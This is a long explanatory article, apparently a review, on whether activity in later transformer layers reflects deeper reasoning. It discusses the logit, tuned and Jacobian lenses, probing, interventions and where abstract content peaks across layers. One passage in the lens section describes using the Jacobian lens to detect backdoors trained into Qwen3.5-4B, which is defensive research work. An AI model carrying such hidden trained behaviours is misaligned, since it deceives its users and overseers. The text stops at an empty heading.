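# Does computation in later layers mean deeper reasoning in language models?

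## Layers, depth and what "deeper reasoning" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most current ones are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. A layer's depth is its position in that stack. Researchers and commentators often treat activity in the later layers as a sign of deeper reasoning, meaning more abstract thought, harder thought, or both. Whether that is right depends on what a layer does and on which meaning of "deeper" is intended.

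### One forward pass

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, usually a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text (only from earlier positions, in models that generate text), and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the standard form, which amounts to

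h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

where h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l. The feed-forward step works on the stream with the attention output already in it. Before each step a normalisation rescales a copy of the vector, so that the step receives inputs of a steady size, while the stream itself carries on unscaled.

Since layers only add, the last vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, derives this sum by unrolling the equation above. What an early layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

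To predict the next token, the model normalises the last layer's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A vector from a middle layer has the same number of entries, so researchers can apply the same steps to it, a technique called the logit lens. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To generate text, the model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs another forward pass.

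### The same arithmetic for every token

Nothing in this procedure depends on how hard the next token is to predict. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the cost of a forward pass at roughly

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

operations per token, where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and width is the length of the residual-stream vector. The factor of two in the first term comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts the same way. Take a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The first term is 14 billion operations. With 1,000 tokens of context the second is about 0.26 billion, and doubling the context adds less than 2% to the total. The cost moves a little with the length of the text. It does not move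 with the difficulty of the question.

The word "States" after "the United" thus takes about as much computation to predict as the last digit of a long multiplication. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) treats this as waste and proposes a gate that can shrink a layer's update for a given token. Other designs reuse a block of layers a variable number of times. In one such looped model, *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports that stopping each token once its vector had converged took 4.94 loops on average and matched the quality of running eight loops for every token. A model like that can literally give a hard token more computation, which a standard transformer can't do.

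A late layer performs the same multiplications on a comma as on the answer to an exam question, so "more effort in later layers" cannot mean more operations. How far the layer's output moves the vector does vary, as does how much the final prediction depends on that movement. Calling either of these "effort" requires evidence that it correlates with difficulty.

### Where the assumption comes from

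The association between depth and abstraction comes partly from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected the activity inside an image classifier back onto pixels to see what each layer responded to. Layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. An image classifier has to output a category such as "dog", so some increase in abstraction is built into its task. A language model has to output one particular token, with a particular spelling in a particular language, which gives no reason to expect its most abstract content in the final layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the clearest rule-like representations in the middle layers.

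For language, the usual reference is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). BERT is an older transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Tenney and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover linguistic labels from its layers. They found that parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order held on average but often not in single sentences. For "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, and switched to an organisation only after the semantic role had become clear. Information about meaning was also spread over nearly the whole network. A follow-up on a Dutch and a multilingual model, *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020),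 found a similar order and also found task information distributed between layers.

Despite these qualifications, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) still cites the BERT work for a simpler account. Early layers process word identity and syntax, middle layers build meaning, and late layers compress the result towards an output, so even on this account meaning peaks before the final layers.

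The link between depth and difficulty also comes from research on image classifiers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur labelled each image at a series of layers by a vote among the 30 training images with the closest vectors. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every later vote agrees with the network's final answer. Clear, typical images had a low prediction depth, while mislabelled or confusing ones settled only at the end. Average prediction depth also followed the intuitive ranking of datasets by difficulty, from Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) up to the hundred-category CIFAR100. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied the measure to language models, as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing.

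Baldock and colleagues found that a network's predictions tend to settle in later layers when examples are harder. But an example can be hard because it is mislabelled. A network can give the "right" answer for a mislabelled picture of a clock only by memorising it, which is very different from deeper reasoning. The paper concludes that early layers generalise and later layers memorise.

### Three claims

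The idea that later layers reason more deeply runs together at least three claims, which need different evidence.

The abstraction claim is that later layers hold more abstract content than earlier ones. If this is right, then for the prompt "The opposite of small is", early layers hold mostly the word "small" and its grammatical class, while late layers hold something like the concept of large size, in much the same form as if the prompt were in French.

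The serial-step claim is that later layers carry out later steps of a chain of reasoning. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, test models on short family stories. In one story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Gregory has a son called Jim, Jim has a brother Adrian, and Adrian has a brother Juan. The model must supply the word for Juan's relation to Kenneth, which is "grandson." If the serial-step claim is right, some layer works out that Gregory is Kenneth's son, and a later one uses that result to work out that Jim is Kenneth's grandson. The reason to expect this, given by Csordás and colleagues, is that a standard transformer has no loop across layers, so a step that needs an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers limits how long the chain can get. This argument shows where the steps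 would have to occur if a model chained them within one pass, but not that models do chain them. A model might instead guess "grandson" from the story's general features.

The effort claim is that a prediction took more thinking if it depends on later layers or keeps changing in them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) state this most directly in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*. They associate a token's prediction stabilising early with less thinking, and sustained revision in deeper layers with "greater thinking". In their example, an answer by the 36-layer model GPT-OSS-120B, words like "and" and "is" often settle at shallow layers, whereas tokens that follow "+" or "=" settle late. They introduce the idea with "we posit" and use it as the premise of their deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens that settle late. They support it by correlating the ratio with accuracy.

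Each of these claims could be true while the other two are false. A model might turn word forms into meanings layer by layer, on the same schedule for every token. Its later layers would hold more abstract content, but there would be no chain of steps, and the model would process hard tokens the same way as easy ones. Another model might add long numbers column by column, using a few layers for each column. Every step would need the carry from the one before, so the serial-step claim would hold, but the last column would be no more abstract than the first. If the model ran the same routine on 0002 + 0002 as on a sum full of carries, activity in its later layers would not indicate effort either. A third model might recall surnames from many weak clues, with each layer adding a little evidence in no particular order. It would settle on rare names later than common ones, so the effort claim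 would hold without any chain of steps or rise in abstraction.

These models are invented, and real ones may well mix all three patterns. A result about one claim does not carry over to the others. A token that settles late is at most evidence about effort, and a probe that finds meaning in higher layers than syntax is no evidence that the model works through steps.

### Depth is not length

By "reasoning models", people mostly mean models that write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in the form of tokens, before they answer. More effort of this kind does mean more operations, because every token takes a full forward pass. A chain of 1,000 tokens takes the 7-billion-parameter model above at least 14 trillion operations.

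Writing a step down also lets every layer work on it. Within a single pass, a result that first appears at layer 20 can reach only the layers above, at the same position or later ones. Once the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the next pass at the bottom layer. Curth and colleagues cite theoretical work that attributes the success of chain of thought to this extra effective depth. A model could therefore carry out a long argument over hundreds of tokens while each pass did one small, shallow piece of it. To separate depth within a pass from depth gained by writing tokens, Curth and colleagues allow only single-token answers, which confines the computation they study to one pass.

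### What a researcher can decode, and what the model uses

In a readout, a researcher uses a probe or the logit lens to decode something from a vector inside the network. In an intervention, the researcher changes the vector, or removes a layer, and observes how the output changes. A readout shows that information is available at some depth, but only an intervention shows whether the rest of the network uses it.

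A probe can accurately detect information that matters little to a model's predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT's final vectors, then erased the directions that the probes relied on, repeating this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. A probe could tell whether a token began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for that guess. Erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. These figures are so high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas erasing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance for word prediction.

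Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not by the end. Their results from erasing properties at individual layers partly conflict with the order Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early, but erasing them did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, a loss of 41 points, although a probe could easily decode them at every layer. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the two papers studied BERT models of different sizes and the pattern changed when the word was hidden. It does show that where a property can be decoded and where it matters can differ in much the same network.

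Another intervention is activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another to see whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. Curth and colleagues change one relation in a family story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changes. They then copy a single vector from the original run into the run on the changed story. If the original answer returns, that vector carried the relevant information at that layer and position.

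Interventions can mislead too. Erasing one property may damage others that correlate with it, which is why Elazar and colleagues needed controls. Other parts of a network may also compensate for a missing one, which Barez and colleagues list among the obstacles to controlling a model through its internals. A removal that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes a lot.

### Measuring how far apart two predictions are

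Many of these experiments end by comparing two probability distributions, such as a middle-layer readout and the final prediction, or the output before and after an intervention. Two measures are common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

summed over all tokens x. The Jensen–Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions into M = (P + Q)/2 and then compares entropies, where the entropy H of a distribution measures how uncertain it is:

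JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens, "yes" and "no". The final prediction P gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a middle layer's readout Q gives 0.5 and 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, KL(P‖Q) is 0.53 bits but KL(Q‖P) is 0.74, so the order matters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.15 in either order. If the middle layer instead gives "yes" a probability of one in a million, KL(P‖Q) rises to about 17.5 bits, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence rises to 0.76 but cannot exceed 1. Chen and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is symmetric and bounded, while Csordás and colleagues use KL to compare middle layers with the final output.

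The choice of measure affects what counts as a big change, because KL can become very large over a token to which an early layer gave almost no probability. Neither measure accounts for what the tokens mean, so moving a given amount of probability from "big" to "large" scores the same as moving it from "guilty" to "innocent", if the starting probabilities are the same. A high divergence at a late layer shows that the prediction had not yet settled there, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the remaining layers were reasoning or choosing between synonyms.

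## Reading a prediction from an unfinished forward pass

Lenses are methods for turning a middle layer's vector into token probabilities. Three are in common use, including the logit lens. Each can give different probabilities for the same vector, which matters because many measurements of depth start by applying one of them.

### The logit lens

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's own output step to the middle vector:

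logit lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U norm(h(l)))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that using the logit lens amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. The logit lens needs no training, and on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, its readouts move fairly steadily towards the final prediction from layer to layer.

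Skipping the remaining layers only makes sense if middle layers store information in the final layer's coordinates. The direction that stands for "red" at layer 15 has to be roughly the direction that the unembedding matrix turns into a high score for "red". The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix, while earlier ones may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. In the open model Pythia 12B, how the vector's entries vary together changes steadily from layer to layer, so distant layers resemble each other less than neighbouring ones.

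The logit lens works poorly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions* reports no interpretable readouts before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers is often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. Someone using these readouts to find when the model forms its prediction would see the input token repeated through most of the layers, followed by an abrupt switch to an answer.

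The logit lens also favours certain tokens whatever the input. The same paper measured this bias by averaging the readouts over a large sample of text and comparing them with the model's average output. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by 0.0068 bits. The bias weakens the case for interpreting the readouts as the beliefs of a rational reasoner who revises a first guess as evidence comes in. An observer who knows which tokens the lens underrates can predict that their probability will rise, but a rational reasoner's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction.

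### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

A(l) is a square matrix, and b(l) is a fixed vector that the lens adds for every input. Researchers train both on ordinary text, leaving the model itself frozen, to minimise

KL(final prediction ‖ tuned-lens readout)

Training fits the correction to the model's own output rather than the true next token, so it doesn't reward the correction for adding information about the text that the model lacks. Training a full set of corrections takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens was much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens, predicted text better at almost every depth, and gave usable readouts on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

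Barez and colleagues class both lenses as correlational, but the tuned lens passed one causal test. Its developers searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions whose erasure most changed the lens's readout, then erased the same directions in the model itself. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and the developers found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. So the tuned lens relies on features that the model also uses, though it could still misrepresent how far the model has processed them by a given layer.

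A lens trained to match a model's final answer can output that answer before the model has computed it. Suppose a model has worked out "Mars" on the way to answering "red". The lens can learn that vectors like this one usually lead to "red" and output "red", even though the layers that get from the planet to its colour have not run yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output. On one such prompt, its top token was "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

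In roughly the first third of the network, they found that training had left the matrix A(l) close to the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and that almost all of the difference from the logit lens came from b(l). Since b(l) is the same for every input, the tuned lens's better predictions at those layers reflect the tokens the model tends to predict in general, and are not evidence that it has begun to compute an answer to the particular prompt.

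### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a readout of what a vector does to the model's output, as opposed to what usually follows it. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. In this case, each entry records how much one entry of the final vector changes when one entry of the middle vector increases very slightly. If f stands for the computation in the remaining layers and δ for a small change to the middle vector, then

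f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Jδ

Because of attention, a change at position t can affect the final vectors at t and at every later position. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of these, and over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h(l)))

The logit lens is the special case where J(l) is the identity matrix. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with the model's use of that word in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency. A token at the top of the readout is therefore one that the vector tends to make the model say across many contexts, either as the next token or later.

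Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the line between causal and correlational is thinner than it looks. If the vectors at a layer followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression:

J(l) = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where y is the average of the present and future final vectors. The causal estimate and the best correlational fit would then be the same matrix. (It still wouldn't be the tuned lens, which targets only the next token.) Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real transformer vectors are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues treat this departure as one source of error, and the curvature of f, which no single matrix can reproduce, as another. On the open model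 Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the layer got closer to the output. This would explain why Jacobian-lens readouts are mostly noise in the early layers: too much computation lies ahead for one matrix to stand in for it.

Averaging has a cost as well. Ostrow and colleagues show that an average Jacobian can look quite unlike any of the Jacobians that went into it, and that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is a product of three factors:

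‖J(l) v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1, and measure how steady the effect is across later positions (ρ_τ) and how consistent it is across contexts (ρ_c). A direction that raises the score of "yes" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half has an average effect of zero, so the lens gives it no weight, however much the model relies on it. A document's topic tends to have a steady effect across later positions, while a word's grammatical type does not. The Jacobian lens is therefore best at finding content that changes slowly and has the same effect across contexts, and its failure to show something is weak evidence that it is absent.

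### One vector under three lenses

Suppose a toy model has vectors with three entries and a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mars", "red" and "general". Its unembedding matrix is the identity, so each token's score is the corresponding entry of the vector. The example omits normalisation, which would change the probabilities here but not the tokens' ranking. At some middle layer, the vector is h = (1, 0, 2).

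The logit lens uses these numbers as they stand, so "general" comes first.

Suppose the later layers, on average, move whatever is in the third entry into the first. The average Jacobian then has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by h gives (3, 0, 0), so the Jacobian lens ranks "Mars" first. The vector h already encoded the planet, mostly in coordinates that the output step would wrongly decode as "general".

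Suppose also that the model's final prediction is often "red" on the text used to train the tuned lens, and that training has left A as the identity and set b = (0, 4, 0). The tuned lens then adds b to get (1, 4, 2) and ranks "red" first. It would also rank "red" first if given a vector of zeros.

| Lens | Vector passed to the softmax | Top token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (1, 0, 2) | general | 67% |
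| Tuned | (1, 4, 2) | red | 84% |
| Jacobian | (3, 0, 0) | Mars | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt with the unspoken step "Mars", Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it gave fragments such as "vah" and "general".

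They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor the model's prediction, and a lens scored well if it ranked that word highly at any layer. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions that chain facts together and large on others, such as arithmetic with several operations. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost none of the intermediate words on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

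Interventions supported the same conclusion. On the fact-chaining questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Part of this difference is expected by definition, because the Jacobian lens picks directions by their average effect on outputs. Swapping one intermediate word for another provided stronger evidence. The model gave the answer that fitted the new word substantially more often when the swap used the Jacobian lens's directions than when it used the other lenses' directions.

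The Jacobian lens also has biases. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it on Qwen3.5-4B to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model. They compared the altered model's weights with the original's, turned the differences into ranked lists of tokens, and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. Compared with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens improved that word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, largely avoided this problem. It sorts vectors into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps on a set of practice questions. This weighting makes it partly a trained lens again, though it is trained to reveal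 the intermediate step rather than the final answer.

All three lenses can show only single tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a scenario about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext", and a reader had to guess the rest.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent researcher compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the full model's predicted next token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at 1 of 23 layers, where the two median ranks were 220 and 221. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

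A simple coding error is unlikely to explain this. With J(l) set to the identity, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its slopes matched direct numerical estimates. Averaging over 150 sequences instead of 30 changed almost nothing. The start of each prompt was another possible cause. The original code leaves out the first 16 positions because, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, they have unusual statistics and attract attention regardless of what they contain. Leaving them out on GPT-2 small improved the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer.

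But the Jacobian lens can fail this test and still be working properly, because it isn't meant to recover the next token. For example, it may correctly rank "Mars" first when a model is representing Mars but is about to output "red". On this measure, the GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper. Gurnee and colleagues reported that on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens agreed with the model's next-token prediction less than either of the other lenses did, and that its KL divergence was higher than even the logit lens's over most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect".

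That answer doesn't cover the replication's results for tokens one to five places further on, where a method that averages over later positions ought to do well. At the one layer tested in GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats, or a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap widened from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to 7.3 at the furthest. The lens estimates what a vector makes the model likely to output across many contexts, not which words come next in a particular text, but that doesn't show that it reveals anything useful in GPT-2. The replication could not test whether the lens detects intermediate steps, which is what it is supposed to be good at, because it had no prompts where those steps were known.

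The deciding experiment would be to run the intermediate-word test on GPT-2, using only questions it can answer. GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case for the Jacobian lens, because the logit lens already works well on it, leaving little to correct, and because such a small model may take few unstated intermediate steps. For now, the result counts against using the Jacobian lens as a general replacement for the logit lens or assuming that its advantage on Claude carries over to small models.

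The replication also showed that good scores in early layers can be misleading. GPT-2's output step contains a fixed offset that correlates with how common each token is (r = 0.66), so a lens can rank the right token highly just because that token is common. After the researcher subtracted the offset, the right token's median rank at the lowest layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still did better, but much of its apparent success at early prediction had come from word frequency.

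### When a token becomes readable late

The layer at which a lens first shows a token may not be the layer at which the model computed it. A copy of a model could rotate the residual stream after layer 10 and rotate it back after layer 25, with the layers in between adjusted to match. The copy would carry out the same computation and give the same outputs, but anything the original had computed by layer 12 would stay unreadable under the logit lens until layer 25, so the copy would seem to compute it much later than the original.

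Real models show milder versions of this. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts, while the logit lens showed mostly noise throughout. Someone using only the logit lens might have concluded that the model did nothing recognisable with the sequence. In the first third of the network, all three lenses gave noise, and their top tokens almost never matched. This is a result about the lenses, and it doesn't show how much the model had already computed.

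At best, a readout shows the latest layer at which the model could have first had the information. If "Mars" appears at layer 30 because of this particular input, the model had the information by then and may have had it much earlier. Even this inference needs care with the tuned lens, since an early "red" may only mean that the vector already contained enough to guess the answer.

The choice of lens can reverse a finding about difficulty. *Eliciting Latent Predictions* compared prediction depth (the layer where the top answer settles) with the point in training after which the model's final answer stopped changing, for each example in a set of multiple-choice tasks, using Pythia 12B. The second is a standard measure of how hard an example is to learn. With the tuned lens, the two correlated positively on all 11 tasks reported. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing,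 the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the correlations were 0.409 and −0.099, respectively.

The tuned lens did not always give the stronger correlation. On RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, its correlation was 0.156, compared with 0.347 for the logit lens. But on QQP, with the same model and examples, the hard examples appeared late in the network under one lens and early under the other. Settling depth, the first layer whose readout comes close to the final prediction, also depends on the choice of lens.

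## Where abstract content appears across the layers

Most studies of language models find that abstract content becomes easier to detect over the first part of the network, peaks somewhere in the middle or upper layers, and declines as the prediction narrows to a particular token. If the abstraction claim is right, measures of abstract content should instead rise through the whole network and be highest at the end. The studies differ more on where the peak is, partly because they measure different things.

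### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to divide the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. In the early band, the readouts are noise. The middle band runs from about a third of the way through the network (around the layer they label L38) to shortly before the output (around L92). Readouts there often name ideas that are neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the output. In the final band, the readouts turn into the next token. For instance, when the researchers asked the model to count to five while introspecting, the middle layers gave words like "halfway" and "done", and the last few layers gave the next token.

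Several measures put the boundaries in roughly the same places. One uses the lens's directions, of which there is one per token at each layer. For each pair of layers, Gurnee and colleagues compared which tokens had similar directions. The layers fell into three blocks, with high similarity inside each block and low similarity between them. In some models the change is more gradual, and sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Three other measures come from the readouts:

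| Measure | Early band | Middle band | Final band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy (how often the lens's top tokens include the model's prediction) | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis (how far a few tokens' scores stand out from the rest) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence (how often the same token stays on top at nearby positions, relative to shuffled positions) | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |

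Persistence comes closest to measuring abstraction, because the topic of a passage stays the same over many tokens while spellings and word endings change with each one. But the Jacobian lens is biased toward slowly changing content because it averages effects over later positions. This bias fades near the output, as the average Jacobian approaches the identity, so the lens itself may account for part of the drop in persistence in the later layers.

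The early boundary is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the first third could mean that those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or merely that the lens can't resolve it. To test the boundary without the lens, they gave the model blends of two country names. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's input vector with

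(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where e_A and e_B are the input vectors of two countries, and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting vector lay along the line from pure B to pure A. In the early layers, this position moved smoothly with α. From around L38 onwards, it stayed near one end and then flipped to the other at some threshold. They repeated this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

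The model settles on one country at the early boundary, regardless of what the lens can read. This is different from moving from concrete to abstract content, and the experiment doesn't rule out abstract content in earlier layers.

Even in the middle band, most of the information in a vector isn't abstract. A typical vector there contained about 25 lens directions at above-chance strength. Together, these explained at most 10% more of the variation between vectors than the same number of random directions did. Low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping made up most of the rest.

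### Four stages of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing a model's layers into four stages. The proposal is based on 16 open models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first stage, detokenization, combines pieces of words into words and names. The second, feature engineering, builds features such as a word's meaning in context. The third, prediction ensembling, turns these features into candidates for the next token, and the fourth, residual sharpening, removes the unlikely ones.

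The evidence for detokenization is that attention in early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, part of the attention step in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word to its last piece. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to locate the process at layer 1 of Llama2-7B. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last piece's own vector. Going from fragments to whole words is a step towards abstraction, and it happens in early layers, where the Jacobian lens gives only noise on Claude. The models are different, but this is some reason to doubt that Claude's early band is empty.

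For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Logit-lens predictions of the next token were still very uncertain in the early and middle layers, so the word's meaning was available well before the model had a clear prediction. Later layers may store the meaning in a form that a linear probe can't detect, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost it.

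The evidence for the last two stages comes partly from counting neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward step. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint, are most common at about 85% of depth, and become rarer in the last 10%, where suppression neurons outnumber them. Consistent with these counts, running a block of five layers twice made the output more certain when the block came from the second half of the network.

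Counting prediction neurons, like using the logit lens, assumes that a layer writes in the output's coordinates, so the counts would miss an early neuron that promotes "Paris" in other coordinates. This makes the late position of prediction neurons weaker evidence than it looks. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may take different routes. In the version published in 2025, they call the scheme a hypothesis.

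The four stages and the three bands are roughly compatible. The open models start shifting towards next-token prediction near the midpoint, whereas Claude's abstract band continues almost to the end. But Claude's next-token accuracy rises slowly throughout that band, so abstract content and candidates for the next token seem to coexist through much of the network.

### How useful each layer's vectors are

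Unlike those two schemes, *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures how useful a layer's content is for tasks other than predicting text. It treats the output of every layer as an embedding, a vector that stands for a whole text, and scores the embeddings on 32 tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark. The tasks involve classifying texts, grouping them, or ranking them by relevance. The models tested include Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which processes text without attention.

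In nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison favours intermediate layers somewhat, since there are many of them and only one final layer. However, scores averaged over all 32 tasks were also higher in the middle than at the end. Vectors score well on such tasks when they place texts with similar topics or sentiments close together regardless of wording, so the tasks are a reasonable but indirect test of abstraction.

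Skean and colleagues connect the result to compression. Let Z be a matrix with one row for each token's vector in a prompt, and let λ(i) be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which show how much of the content lies along each direction. With p(i) as each eigenvalue's share of their total, the prompt's entropy is

S = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

The entropy S is 0 if all the vectors lie along one direction and log 8 if they spread evenly over eight. In Pythia, S dips in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger models and grows during training. The suggested explanation is that the middle layers discard details and keep what matters. This can't fully explain why intermediate layers outperform the final one, because they also do so in BERT, where entropy stays high throughout, and in Mamba, where it changes little.

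Skean and colleagues also tested five image models. In four of them, accuracy at recognising objects rose until the final layers. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in the middle layers. AIM is trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, so they infer that next-item prediction causes the middle peak. A single image model is weak evidence, and BERT's middle layers also do better than its final ones, though it isn't trained on next-item prediction. Still, the contrast fits the idea that a network's last layers specialise in the task it was trained on.

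### From common words to fitting ones

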